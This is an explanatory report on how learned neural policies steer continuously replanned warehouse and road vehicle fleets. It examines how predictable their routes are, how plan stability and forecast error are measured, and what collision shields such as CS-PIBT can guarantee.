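# Predictability and Verification of Learned Routing Policies in Continuously Replanned Vehicle Fleets

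## How do these routing systems work, and what does the learned part decide?

A continuously replanned vehicle fleet is a group of vehicles whose routes a computer recalculates every few seconds, or several times a second, as they travel. The best-documented examples are in large warehouses, where hundreds of wheeled robots carry shelves or parcels between storage areas and the people who pack orders. Fleets of ride-hailing cars and delivery vans work similarly. Companies have often relied on routing algorithms that experts wrote. Researchers now use a learned policy for part of the routing. This policy is a neural network that maps the observed state of the fleet to a routing decision. It learns the mapping either by imitation, copying the moves of an existing planner, or by reinforcement learning, using trial and error in a simulator with a numerical reward.

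The change can make the fleet hard to predict, since an operator may not know where a given robot will be in a minute. It also makes the routing hard to verify, since nobody can tell from a network's weights whether it will ever steer the fleet into a jam. According to MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly*, a firm may have to shut an entire warehouse for hours to clear a jam by hand. How hard both problems are depends a good deal on what the network decides, which varies widely among existing systems.

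### Multi-agent path finding and its relative on the road

The standard model of a warehouse fleet is multi-agent path finding (MAPF), the problem of finding paths for many vehicles on a shared map so that no two collide. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Where Paths Collide*, a survey of more than 200 papers, give the usual formulation. The floor becomes a graph, most often a grid, whose vertices are places where a vehicle can stand and whose edges are the permitted moves between them. Time runs in equal steps. At each step a vehicle moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Vehicle i has a start and a goal, and its path πᵢ gives the cell it occupies at every step t. A valid set of paths contains neither of the following:

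- a vertex conflict, in which two vehicles occupy the same cell at the same step: πᵢ(t) = πⱼ(t);
- an edge conflict, also known as a swapping conflict, in which two vehicles exchange cells during one step: πᵢ(t) = πⱼ(t+1) and πᵢ(t+1) = πⱼ(t).

The rule against edge conflicts prevents two robots from swapping places in a narrow aisle, where they would collide without occupying the same cell at the same time.

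In the "one-shot" version, every vehicle has a single goal, and the objective is to minimise either the total travel time or the arrival time of the last vehicle. Finding the best solution is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Warehouses need the "lifelong" version, in which a vehicle receives a new goal as soon as it reaches its current one. Because there is no final arrival, the objective is instead to maximise throughput, the number of tasks the fleet completes in a given time. Lifelong MAPF is harder to do well because each plan sets the starting positions for the next. Paths that look efficient for the next twenty steps can leave thirty robots crowded around the entrance to one aisle.

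Both versions assume that all vehicles move in lockstep and that every move takes the same time, which is not true of physical robots.

On public roads, the corresponding problem is dynamic vehicle routing. Passengers or parcel customers send requests throughout the day. The planner decides which vehicle serves which request and in what order, and revises both as new requests and delays come in. In the warehouse model, the plan itself keeps the robots apart, but a road-fleet planner cannot reserve a stretch of street for one car, because most of the traffic belongs to other people. The driver or the car's driving software must avoid collisions instead, so a poor decision by the planner mostly causes delays.

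### One replanning cycle, step by step

Because lifelong MAPF has no end, planners often use a rolling horizon. The planner computes paths for the next w steps (the planning horizon), the vehicles carry out the first h of those steps (the execution horizon), and the planner then replans from their new positions. Each round is called a replanning cycle.

RL-RH-PP (reinforcement-learning-guided rolling-horizon prioritized planning) is a research system from MIT and Symbotic, a warehouse-automation company. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes its whole planning cycle in detail. By default, the system plans 20 steps ahead (w = 20) and replans after every five steps (h = 5). Each cycle therefore discards and recomputes the last fifteen steps of the previous plan, and a simulated run of 800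 steps contains 160 cycles.

The cycle begins with a conventional routine that computes each robot's shortest path from its current cell through its queue of goals, ignoring the other robots. These paths are the network's only input. Jams are likely where many paths cross at about the same time, so the paths contain most of the information the network needs in compact form, though they leave out other features of the fleet's state.

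The network turns the paths into rankings of the robots. It stores a list of learned numbers for every drivable cell of the map, so that a path becomes a sequence of such lists. Layers of attention, the mechanism by which language models weigh each word against the others, then relate the steps of each path to one another and the robots to one another at each step. A decoder builds a priority order from the result, one robot at a time. At every draw each robot i that is still unranked has a score ρᵢ, and the decoder picks it with probability

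exp(ρᵢ) / Σ exp(ρᵥ),

where the sum runs over all robots still unranked. After N draws the order is complete. The decoder does this K times in parallel, and K is 5 in the main tests. For 120 robots there are 120! possible orders, about 7 × 10¹⁹⁸, and the network's contribution is to propose five that are worth trying. Because it draws at random, the same floor state can lead to a different five on another occasion.

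A conventional planner tries each priority order using prioritized planning, a method that dates from 1987. It plans a path for the first robot in the order, avoiding only the walls and shelves. Each robot after it must also avoid being in the same place at the same time as any robot whose path is already fixed. The method is fast because the work grows only in proportion to the number of robots, but every route may be blocked for a robot low in the order. If that happens, the planner gives the robot its shortest path regardless of the others and marks the plan as infeasible.

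Each order then receives a cost:

cost = (1/N) Σ (eᵢ + β sᵢ),

where eᵢ is the length of robot i's path, sᵢ is 1 if the planner found no free path for it and 0 otherwise, and β is a penalty, 100 in the main tests. The order with the lowest cost wins. (Zheng and colleagues first print the formula with a minus sign in front, which would reverse the choice, and later without it; their description fits the later version.) If even the winning order leaves conflicts, a repair routine inserts waits until none remain within the window. The robots carry out five steps, and the next cycle begins.

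The network proposes rankings of the robots, and a fixed formula picks among them. The network never chooses which cell a robot enters, but a ranking can still change routes a great deal. In an example that Zheng and colleagues constructed, one robot stands near the exit of a narrow aisle, close to its goal, and another is stuck deeper in the crowd. The network ranks the stuck robot higher, so the planner gives it a path straight through the place where the other robot is standing. The lower-ranked robot can only back away from its goal and return later. Ordinary search works out each step of that detour from the order the network proposed.

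What the network has learned to prefer depends on the reward in training:

R = −(1/N) Σ (dᵢ + κ cᵢ + σ sᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the average distance from robot i to its queued goals after it has moved, cᵢ is 1 if the robot's planned actions for the next h steps are all waits, and sᵢ is again 1 if the planner found no path for it. The weights κ and σ are both 1,000. Rewards in later cycles count almost as much as immediate ones during training (the discount factor is 0.99 per step), which encourages the network to prevent jams. The formula has no term for keeping a robot on its previous route, so training favors stable plans only when they help throughput.

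### Four jobs for a network

RL-RH-PP is one of several designs in which a network steers a conventional planner. In 2024 Zhongxia Yan and Cathy Wu at MIT built a network that picks which robots to replan. In a warehouse with 800 robots, it might compare groups of 40 and predict which group offers the largest improvement. A search-based solver then replans that group while keeping the other 760 robots on their existing paths, and the network picks again. OnlineGGO learns a changing penalty for each stretch of floor, so that a rule-based planner avoids stretches with high penalties. In all these designs, a program that engineers can read produces the moves, and the learned part shapes that program's inputs.

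A more ambitious design lets the network choose each vehicle's next move. SILLM and MAPF-GPT, both from 2025, learned to do this by imitating planners. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (Choe, 2026) trained a policy for the same job without a planner to imitate, rewarding only the number of completed goals. The network has 39,615 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. At each step, it processes the whole map with its traffic and gives every cell a set of scores for waiting there or leaving in each of the four directions. A second stage combines these scores with each agent's own preference for short routes, looking four steps ahead. A third stage shifts demand away from cells where it is too high. Each agent then takes its most probable action.

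Even here, fixed rules still resolve conflicts between agents. Choe's agents choose independently at the last stage, so two of them can claim the same cell, and the simulator's movement rules cancel such moves. SILLM, as Choe describes it, passes its learned preferences to PIBT, a rule-based method that settles contested cells by local priorities. An operator would notice the difference from RL-RH-PP in the output. RL-RH-PP plans a twenty-step path for each robot, and at least the first five steps will happen if the robots keep to the plan. Choe's policy produces one move per agent and then starts over, so there is no planned path to display.

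The technical report *DEEPFLEET* (Agaskar, Siva and colleagues, 2025) describes four neural networks that Amazon trained on the recorded movements of its warehouse robots to predict what the fleet will do next. The most accurate of the four on most measures processes one robot at a time. It receives the states of the 30 nearest robots, the positions of the 100 nearest floor markers and the 100 nearest objects, and the robot's last five states and actions. It outputs a probability for each possible next action, such as driving forward, turning, lifting a shelf or waiting. A simple simulation carries out the predicted actions for all robots, makes a robot wait if its way is already taken, and feeds the new state back into the model. Repeating this gives a forecast of the whole floor for the next minute. Forecast errors differ considerably between the four models.

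A forecast affects a robot's movement only when a controller acts on it. Agaskar and colleagues list congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and proactive rescheduling as intended uses, and write that they are still working to develop such applications. But a model that predicts a robot's next action well could also issue that action as a command, and it would then raise the same questions as a policy that chooses moves.

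The remaining job is matching vehicles to requests, the core of ride-hailing dispatch. In a typical scheme, the dispatcher collects open requests and free cars over a short interval and pairs them to maximize their total score. The score can simply favor short pickup times. A learned version can add an estimate of how useful the car will be afterwards in the district where the trip ends. The network then supplies the scores, a standard matching algorithm forms the pairs, and navigation software picks the streets. A passenger or driver may find the choice of car hard to understand even when the route is ordinary.

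Warehouses must also decide which robot fetches which shelf. RL-RH-PP takes these assignments as given. Zheng and colleagues suggest extending the decoder to output robot-task pairs instead of only a ranking. The network would then influence where robots go as well as which robot yields to which.

### How fast the cycles run

Wu gives the best-known figure for how often a warehouse replans, "about every 100 milliseconds", in MIT News' *New AI model could streamline operations in a robotic warehouse* (2024). That is ten times a second, or 864,000 times a day. She is describing such warehouses in general, not reporting a measurement from a particular site, although Amazon helped fund the research. The DeepFleet report suggests a somewhat slower pace. It calls a forecasting step of about 20 milliseconds fast enough for control loops that run one to five times a second, or 86,400 to 432,000 times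 a day.

RL-RH-PP takes longer than Wu's figure. With five candidate orders (K = 5) and 80 to 120 robots, a cycle took 0.65 to 0.99 seconds in tests by Zheng and colleagues, who allowed every method one second. With a single candidate order, it took 0.12 to 0.26 seconds. Nearly all the extra time goes to the conventional planner, which tries the orders one after another on an ordinary processor. With K = 200, the network produced the orders in just over 32 milliseconds, but the planner needed about nine seconds to evaluate them. Zheng and colleagues propose running those evaluations in parallel, which would help. Choe's policy, which does no search during operation, averaged under 10 milliseconds a step for 10,000 simulated agents.

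A person cannot approve decisions one by one at any of these speeds. Wu's rate, for example, is 600 cycles a minute.

### What is running in real warehouses

Most of the learned systems above exist only in simulation. MIT News calls RL-RH-PP "still far away from real-world deployment", even though Symbotic funded the work and two of its employees co-wrote the paper. The tests used 80 to 120 robots on grid maps. One map follows the general layout of a Symbotic warehouse but not its exact dimensions, and the other is a smaller version of an Amazon-style floor. The researchers left random delays, which any real fleet has, for future work. Simulated fleets have grown quickly. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that studies of learned methods mostly used 10 to 100 agents, whereas SILLM and Choe's policy have both run with 10,000.

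DeepFleet is the main candidate for a learned system in daily use, and the evidence for it comes from the company. When Amazon announced its millionth robot, it said DeepFleet "will coordinate" robot movements across its network and improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. The announcement gives no baseline, list of sites or explanation of how the figure was calculated. The technical report evaluates predictions on seven warehouse floors and does not report any change in travel time. By October 2026, Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) was reporting that, according to the company, DeepFleet had already cut travel time by 10%. The matching figure could be a coincidence or a repetition of the original promise. It is reasonable to believe that Amazon uses DeepFleet in some form, but these accounts do not establish whether it reroutes robots directly or advises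 a conventional controller.

An Amazon announcement is not proof of lasting use. In October 2025 the company presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms and is unrelated to routing, but withdrew it about four months later. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) now carries a note dated 25 February 2026 that Amazon no longer uses the system in operations.

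The next Amazon robot said to choose its own route is a new version of Proteus, which moves heavy carts and can drive among people. In FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*, Scott Dresser, the head of Amazon Robotics, describes how it handles a spoken instruction: "It figures out the priority, the route, the timing." The robot was still in laboratory tests at the time, and Amazon expected to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

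## How predictable are the routes?

A fleet can be predictable in one sense and not in another. An engineer investigating a jam wants to replay it by giving the software the same floor state and getting the same routes. An operator wants to know where a particular robot will go in the next minute. A shift manager cares more about totals, such as how much time the fleet will lose to congestion. Even when replay works perfectly, the operator may still have to guess, because the inputs to a replanning cycle ten seconds from now do not exist yet. Totals can also hold steady while individual routes keep changing.

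### Why a route changes from one cycle to the next

The network is fixed once training ends, but the same input can still produce scores that differ in the last digits between runs. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and because computers round after each addition, adding in a different order can give a slightly different sum. This rarely matters unless two robots' scores nearly tie. Then a difference in the sixth decimal place can reverse their priority order, and the robots ranked below them may have different paths to avoid. An ordinary change on the floor, such as one robot standing a cell further along, can also reverse the order of two robots with nearly tied scores.

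RL-RH-PP's random draws are another source of change. Zheng and colleagues gave the network a small bonus in training for keeping the draws varied, so that it would keep exploring. The repair routine adds more randomness because it takes the robots in random order, and it runs often on a crowded floor. With 120 robots and five candidate orders, the winning order was infeasible in 60% of cycles on the Amazon-style map and in 97% on the Symbotic-style map. Engineers need the random seeds as well as the floor state to replay such a cycle exactly, but the seeds do not help an operator predict the next route.

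Many planners search until a time limit and then use the best plan they have, so the route depends on how busy the computer is. RL-RH-PP can take almost a full second to try five orders. If a controller stopped it after one second, a processor running 25% slower would finish only about four, and the fifth might have given the best plan. *Online Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Švancara, Vlk and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar effect in simulated road intersections. The planners had 30 seconds to fit newly arrived vehicles into existing traffic. Whenever time ran out, the program kept all existing routes and planned only for the new vehicles. When the number of vehicles rose from 17 to 20, two of the three planners rerouted fewer vehicles because they ran out of time more often. A faster computer would probably have produced different routes for the same traffic.

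Real robots also drift from their planned timing. Li, Tinka and colleagues (2020), in *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses*, assume that robots carry out any plan perfectly and leave deviations to other software. Amazon's robots do not move synchronously, according to *DEEPFLEET*. A robot that reaches an intersection half a second late may find another robot already there, and the next planning cycle then starts with robots in different positions from those in the last plan.

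Planners can make routes tolerate small delays. *Should I Replan?* (2026) uses plans in which two robots never occupy the same cell at the same step or at consecutive steps, so a robot that falls one step behind does not immediately collide with the next. It also uses an action dependency graph to record which robot must leave a cell before another may enter. Robots that follow the graph keep their order at each crossing even when they run late, and the planner need not reroute them after every small delay.

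FlexSIPP, the algorithm in *Precomputing Multi-Agent Path Replanning Using Temporal Flexibility* (2026), precomputes a delayed robot's best path for each possible departure time. The best path stays the same over a range of delays and then changes at a "tipping point". In one small example, a delayed robot has four possible paths. One adds no further delay if the robot leaves by step 1, another uses up slack in a second robot's plan, and another goes through a different corridor. An operator could use these precomputed results to see how close a robot is to changing its route.

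Small differences can also build up from one plan to the next. Suppose every cycle had an independent 1% chance of a flip that changed some robot's route. Over the 160 cycles of one of Zheng and colleagues' simulated runs, the chance of at least one such flip would be 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 80%.

New tasks also disturb the plan. Li and colleagues note that giving new goals to a few robots on a dense floor affects almost all the other paths. Švancara and colleagues prove that no planner can always match one that knows every arrival in advance. In their proof, a vehicle has two equally short routes to its goal, on opposite sides of a small grid. Once it has committed to one, a second vehicle appears on that side and gets in its way. Better software cannot remove this uncertainty, because the information arrives too late.

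### Three robots and a one-lane aisle

A small invented example shows how far a near-tie can spread. The floor is a row of seven cells, from (0,1) to (6,1), with four side bays at (1,0), (1,2), (5,0) and (5,2). Shelves fill the rest. The cells (2,1), (3,1) and (4,1) form an aisle one robot wide, where robots cannot pass each other. Three robots each have a shortest path of six steps:

- A: (1,0) → (1,1) → (2,1) → (3,1) → (4,1) → (5,1) → (6,1)
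- B: (5,0) → (5,1) → (4,1) → (3,1) → (2,1) → (1,1) → (0,1)
- C: (1,2) → (1,1) → (2,1) → (3,1) → (4,1) → (5,1) → (5,2)

The network scores vehicles A, B and C at 2.001, 2.000 and 0.500, and a simple planner ranks them by score. A goes straight through. B waits in its bay until A has left the aisle, and C, which may not block B, waits for both. If A's score drops by 0.002, to 1.999, the order becomes B, A, C, so B goes first and C can follow directly behind A.

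| Robot | Order A, B, C | Order B, A, C | Steps at which its cell differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | leaves at once, arrives at step 6 | waits 5 steps, arrives at step 11 | 10 |
| B | waits 5 steps, arrives at step 11 | leaves at once, arrives at step 6 | 10 |
| C | waits 10 steps, arrives at step 16 | waits 6 steps, arrives at step 12 | 9 |
| All three | 33 steps of travel | 29 steps of travel | 29 of 48 |

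Changing one score by one part in a thousand altered 29 of the 48 positions over 16 steps. C arrived four steps earlier, even though its score did not change and it was last in both orders.

The tiny score change hardly affects a planner that draws at random, as RL-RH-PP does. By the formula for the first draw, A and B each have a 45% chance of going first both before and after the change, so which robot goes first was hard to predict from the start. Trying several orders helps if the candidates include both A-B-C and B-A-C, because the cost formula will pick B-A-C for its shorter total. If two candidates had nearly equal costs, a tiny change could again alter which one is chosen.

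An engineer could work out every plan in advance for three robots, which have only six possible orders, but not for 120 robots, which have about 6.7 × 10¹⁹⁸. Many of those orders lead to the same routes, since robots that never meet do not affect one another, but few robots on a crowded floor are that isolated.

### Measuring plan stability

The aisle example lacks what research on automated planning calls "stability". In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared repairing a plan that no longer fits the situation with replanning from scratch. Repair kept more of the old plan and could also be faster. According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), they chose the word "stability" by analogy with control theory.

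The usual measure in this literature is the distance between the old plan π and the new plan π′:

D(π, π′) = |π ∖ π′| + |π′ ∖ π|.

This distance counts the actions in the old plan that are missing from the new one, plus the actions in the new plan that are missing from the old one. Repeated actions count separately, but order does not matter. This works poorly for fleets. In the aisle example, every robot makes the same moves in both plans, and only the waits differ. The distance is 14 if waits count as actions and zero if they do not. An operator viewing the routes as lines on a map would also see no change, although the two plans put A and B in different places at each of the first ten steps.

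A fleet therefore needs a measure that includes time. A simple one is the share of planned positions that survive:

S = (1 / NL) Σᵢ Σₜ mᵢ(t),

where N is the number of robots, L is the number of future steps that both plans cover, and mᵢ(t) is 1 if both plans put robot i in the same cell at step t and 0 otherwise. S is 1 when nothing changes and 0 when every position does. For RL-RH-PP's default settings, L is 15, the part of each plan that the next cycle recomputes. In the aisle example, S is 19/48, or 0.40. For the first five steps alone, which the robots are about to carry out, it is 0.33.

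Under this measure, a robot that keeps its route but runs one step late counts as changed at every step while it moves, even though an operator may not care about the delay. It makes sense to also report how many robots have a changed sequence of cells, since that number doesn't depend on timing.

Neither works for a policy like Choe's, which has no planned path to compare. *On the comparison of plans* (2010) describes the same drawback in factory scheduling. If the software assigns jobs only as machines become free, there is no precise schedule until the jobs have been assigned.

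### What steadier routes cost

One way to get steadier routes is to add a penalty to the cost of each candidate plan:

new cost = cost + λ(1 − S),

where λ sets how much stability matters. Suppose the robots in the aisle example have just adopted the A, B, C plan, and the planner now considers B, A, C. Switching would cut the average travel time from 11 steps to 9.67 but change 60% of the positions. If λ is above about 2.2, the planner keeps the old plan, and the three robots together spend 33 steps instead of 29, about 14% more.

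Švancara and colleagues measured the trade-off in simulation by comparing three planners with a baseline that never reroutes a vehicle already on its way. The first replans all vehicles whenever a new one arrives. The second tries to keep existing routes unless they conflict with a newcomer's path. The third, SubID, also accepts paths up to 10% longer if that avoids a reroute. In the table, a travel-time ratio above 1 means the planner beat the baseline.

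| Planner | Reroutes, 66 vehicles on a large grid | Travel-time ratio | Reroutes, 15 vehicles on small grids | Travel-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replan all vehicles | 32 | 1.009 | 6.45 | 1.17 |
| Replan around conflicts | 16.6 | 1.009 | 3.45 | 1.11 |
| SubID | 5 | 1.008 | 1.5 | 1.04 |

On the large grid, SubID avoided more than four-fifths of the reroutes with almost no loss in travel time. On the small, crowded grids, it lost most of the travel-time gain, but this result is hard to interpret because some of the loss comes from slow computation. With 15 vehicles, SubID ran out of computing time an average of 5.9 times per test, compared with 2.4 times for the planner that replans everyone, and each time it fell back on the baseline. It never ran out of time on the large grid with 66 vehicles.

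The 10% allowance can also compound across replans. After ten replans, a plan could in theory cost about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as much as the best plan then available, although the measured results were far lower.

Worst-case performance is much poorer if vehicles are never rerouted. *A Competitive Analysis of Online Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Ma, 2021) compares planners that learn of vehicles as they arrive with an ideal planner that knows about all of them in advance. If vehicles must keep their first route, the worst-case ratio between their results grows in proportion to the number of vehicles, even if the planner finds the best possible paths for each group of newcomers. Results in ordinary traffic can be much better, as the large grid shows.

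These figures are for travel time in fleets whose vehicles leave once they reach their destinations. Li and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in warehouses, where replanning only the robots that had just reached a goal made paths unnecessarily long and lowered throughput.

Factory planners face the same problem, which they call "nervousness", when a rolling production schedule changes so often that people cannot rely on it. A common remedy is to freeze the schedule for the next few periods. *Enhancing Rolling Horizon Production Planning Through Stochastic Optimization* (2024) tested a related model that commits to production quantities for 1 to 12 periods. Committing for a single period gave the lowest total cost at every load tested, from 85% to 98% of capacity. The paper still concludes that heavily loaded factories need longer commitments to keep their schedules steady.

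A fleet's closest equivalent to a frozen period is the execution horizon. With a longer horizon, operators would know more about the near future, but the fleet would react more slowly. Another option comes from hospital scheduling, where the model in *An integrated rolling horizon approach to increase operating theatre efficiency* (2018) limits the share of patients whose surgery a new schedule may move. A fleet planner could likewise limit the share of robots it reroutes in each cycle, with exceptions for blocked aisles and emergencies.

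### Forecasting a real warehouse floor

The best evidence on forecasting comes from Amazon's recorded robot movements. *DEEPFLEET* tested four models on data that Amazon had kept out of training, covering seven days on seven warehouse floors. It compared each model's forecast of the next 60 seconds with what the robots did.

| Model | How it represents the floor | Parameters | Position error | Congestion delay error |
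|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | One robot and its surroundings | 97 million | 8.68 m | 3.40% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot, plus the whole floor | 840 million | 16.11 m | 9.60% |
| Image-floor | A picture with one pixel per location | 900 million | 25.02 m | 186.56% |
| Graph-floor | A network of connected locations | 13 million | 10.75 m | 14.22% |

The position error is calculated with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses time to line up the predicted and actual paths as closely as possible, then averages the remaining distance. If a robot takes exactly the predicted route but ten seconds late, its error can be close to zero. The robot-centric model's error is 8.68 meters even after this alignment, so its error at a given second is probably larger. Where aisles are narrow, a prediction that is off by this much can place a robot in the wrong aisle.

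The congestion delay error concerns the fleet as a whole. It starts from the share of travel time that robots lose to one another:

delay share = (t_total − t_free) / t_total,

where t_total is the actual travel time and t_free is the time the same trips would take if robots could pass through each other. The error is the relative difference between the forecast share and the real one. If robots really lost 20% of their time, an error of 3.40% would mean a forecast of about 19.3% or 20.7%.

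Totals can be easier to forecast because individual errors partly cancel. In the aisle example, a forecaster who wrongly guesses whether A or B goes first will be off by five steps on each robot's travel time, but their combined travel time is 17 steps either way. The error in C's delay does not cancel, so the delay share for all three robots is 45% under one order and 38% under the other.

The same reasoning applies to a large fleet. Suppose the forecast of each robot's delay has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two robots have a correlation of r. The typical error of the fleet's average delay is then

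σ √((1 + (N − 1)r) / N).

For 120 robots with unrelated errors (r = 0), this is 0.09σ. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 0.33σ, more than three times as large. Jams correlate the errors by delaying many robots at once, so totals are likely to be hardest to forecast when congestion is worst.

The Amazon results fit this account but do not prove it, since an error in meters and an error in percent are not directly comparable. The graph-floor model predicted robots' positions more accurately than the robot-floor model but made a larger error on congestion, so being better at one kind of forecast does not guarantee being better at the other. The comparison between designs is also uneven, because the models differ greatly in size and were trained on between 700,000 and 5 million robot-hours of data. The results also lack a simple baseline, such as assuming that every robot follows its shortest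 path, so it is hard to say how much the networks add.

Zheng and colleagues' simulations give an idea of how steady totals are over a longer run. They repeated each test 16 times with different starting positions and tasks. On the Amazon-style map with 120 robots, throughput per robot averaged 25.56 tasks, plus or minus 0.55, or about 2%. On the tighter Symbotic-style map, the spread was about 3% with 80 robots but 20% with 120 (11.31 tasks, plus or minus 2.21), which is too much for a manager to rely on the total either.

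## What can be guaranteed without opening the network?

Forecasts of a crowded floor are too rough to guarantee much about any one robot. Engineers can still guarantee some behavior, whatever the network outputs, by placing a conventional program between the learned policy and the vehicles. This program, called a collision shield, checks the proposed moves and changes any that would cause a collision. Engineers can read it and prove properties of it without knowing the network's weights. Proving properties of the network itself is a separate and harder task.

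### Four properties an operator might want

The most basic property is that robots never collide. At every step t, any two different robots i and j, following paths πᵢ and πⱼ, neither occupy the same cell (a vertex conflict) nor swap cells (an edge conflict).

This is a safety property, which says that something bad never happens. A liveness property says that something good eventually happens, and for a fleet the good thing is arrival. For every robot i and every goal g that it receives at some step t,

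there is a step t′ ≥ t with πᵢ(t′) = g.

A single collision in the log disproves the safety property, but no log can disprove the liveness property, because a robot that has not arrived by the end of the shift might still arrive later.

A manager is unlikely to be satisfied with "eventually" and may want a deadline, t′ ≤ t + B, for some fixed number of steps B. This bounded waiting is a safety property because a missed deadline can be seen in a log. An operator may also want bounded plan change, meaning that S, the share of planned positions that survive a replanning cycle, never falls below a chosen minimum.

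A parked fleet never collides and never changes its plan. The difficulty is to get those properties and arrival together.

### Freezing robots that would collide

The simplest shield makes robots wait. Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search*, describe it as a loop:

1. The learned policy picks a move for each robot.
2. The shield works out where every robot would end up and looks for collisions.
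3. Every robot involved in a collision waits instead.
4. A waiting robot may now block another one, so the shield returns to step 2 until it finds no more collisions.

The loop must end because each round that finds a collision freezes at least one robot that was still moving, since two waiting robots stand in different cells and cannot collide. With N robots, no collision remains after at most N such rounds. This holds for any network, as long as the robots start in different cells and carry out the moves exactly.

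The repair routine in RL-RH-PP works on the same principle but covers the whole planning horizon of 20 steps. At each step, it takes the robots in random order, checks each one's planned move, and inserts a wait if that move would cause a conflict. Zheng and colleagues state that this guarantees a conflict-free schedule within the horizon but not progress. They give the example of robots in a loop, each waiting to enter the next one's cell.

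Four robots in a two-by-two block of cells can block each other indefinitely without colliding. Suppose A's next move is into B's cell, B's is into C's, C's is into D's and D's is into A's. The routine treats a cell as taken until its occupant has permission to leave, and it checks C first. D has no permission yet, so C waits. B must then wait for C, A for B, and D for A. Starting with a different robot gives the same result. At the next step the robots are in the same cells with the same planned moves, so they wait again, and this repeats until the planner gives one of them a path out of the block.

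Zheng and colleagues report that such deadlocks were uncommon in their tests, but the repair routine does not rule them out. The robots can also livelock, meaning that they keep moving without making progress.

### Looking for another move

A better shield tries a robot's other moves before making it wait. Priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT) does this by letting a high-priority robot push others out of its way. Veerapaneni and colleagues used it to shield learned policies and called the result CS-PIBT.

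In an invented example, cells 1, 2 and 3 lie in a row, with a free side bay next to cell 3. Robot A has the highest priority and C the lowest.

| Robot | Cell | Preferred moves, best first | Freezing shield | CS-PIBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | cell 2, wait | waits | moves to cell 2 |
| B | 2 | cell 1, cell 3, wait | waits | moves to cell 3 |
| C | 3 | cell 2, bay, wait | waits | moves to the bay |

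A and B try to swap cells, and C also tries to enter cell 2, so the freezing shield stops all three. CS-PIBT starts with A and reserves cell 2 for it. B is in that cell, so it temporarily inherits A's priority and chooses next. Its first choice, cell 1, would mean swapping with A, so it takes cell 3. C's first choice, cell 2, is reserved for A, so C moves into the bay.

If a shelf filled the bay, C would have nowhere to go and the program would backtrack. B could not have cell 3, and it could not stay in cell 2 while A had claimed it, so A would have to give up cell 2 and wait. In the worst case every robot waits, which never causes a collision, so the shield always finds a valid answer.

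The learned policy determines each robot's order of preference among its moves. Veerapaneni and colleagues got much better results by drawing this order at random, with more probable moves more likely to come first, than by ranking the moves strictly from most to least probable. Random draws probably help because robots that block one another do not keep proposing the same moves.

CS-PIBT reduces deadlock but does not guarantee that robots reach their goals. The original PIBT ranks moves by their distance to the goal, so the top-priority robot always tries to get closer. CS-PIBT uses a learned policy's ranking instead, and the top-ranked move may not lead toward the goal. If the policy always ranked waiting first, the whole fleet would stay still, and the shield would not intervene because no robots would collide.

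A fleet can avoid every collision and still complete few tasks, even with distance-based preferences. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with 120 robots on the Symbotic-style map, PIBT without a network completed 2.67 tasks per robot, less than a quarter as many as RL-RH-PP.

### How much the shield changes

RL-RH-PP depends heavily on its repair routine, and not only with 120 robots. The table gives the share of cycles in which the winning order needed repair, for orders from the network and for random orders.

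| Map | Source of the orders | 80 robots | 100 robots | 120 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-style | Random | 8.1% | 39% | 88% |
| Amazon-style | Learned | 7.8% | 28% | 60% |
| Symbotic-style | Random | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Symbotic-style | Learned | 34% | 84% | 97% |

The learned orders needed fewer repairs in every case. This fits the training reward, which penalizes the network for each robot without a path. But the advantage almost disappeared with 120 robots on the Symbotic-style map, where the planner had to repair nearly every plan.

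The percentages do not measure how much each repair changed, because a cycle counts as repaired even if only one robot was blocked. If each of 120 robots independently had a 3% chance of finding no free path, about 97% of cycles would need repair, even though fewer than four robots would be blocked per cycle on average. Some of the inserted waits also fall in the last fifteen steps of the plan, which the next cycle discards. The share of executed moves that the repair changed would be more useful.

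Engineers therefore need to assess the network and the shield together. Veerapaneni and colleagues replaced the freezing shield around an existing learned policy, MAGAT, with CS-PIBT. Without retraining, the policy performed better and handled more robots. *Work Smarter Not Harder* (2024) found that CS-PIBT also "significantly changes the learning problem", and that with a good shield, a policy trained by simple imitation could beat earlier learned methods without large-scale data. According to *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), recent studies have largely followed this approach. All of this evidence comes from grid maps.

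A test result therefore applies only to the combination of network and shield that was tested. If engineers change the shield, they should repeat the tests even if the network stays the same. A collision-free log is also weak evidence that the network itself is safe, because the shield can prevent collisions even if the network constantly proposes them. Recording how often the shield intervenes would distinguish such a network from one that rarely proposes collisions.

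This dependence can be easy to miss in simulation. Choe's policy relies on the simulator's movement rules to decide which vehicle gets a contested cell. On a real floor, another program would have to decide this, and its rules would also affect throughput.

### Planners that guarantee arrival

Some planners guarantee that every robot arrives, given enough time. Conflict-Based Search (CBS) plans each robot's path separately, then adds constraints and replans until no conflicts remain. It is complete, meaning it finds a solution whenever one exists, and that solution is optimal. But its computing time can grow exponentially.

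Zheng and colleagues tested a rolling-horizon version of CBS under their one-second limit. With 120 robots on the Amazon-style map, it used the full second, and the same repair routine then had to fix whatever plan it had reached. It completed 2.84 tasks per robot, about a ninth as many as RL-RH-PP. CBS had the strongest theoretical guarantee but completed the fewest tasks, because the guarantee does not hold when the search stops early.

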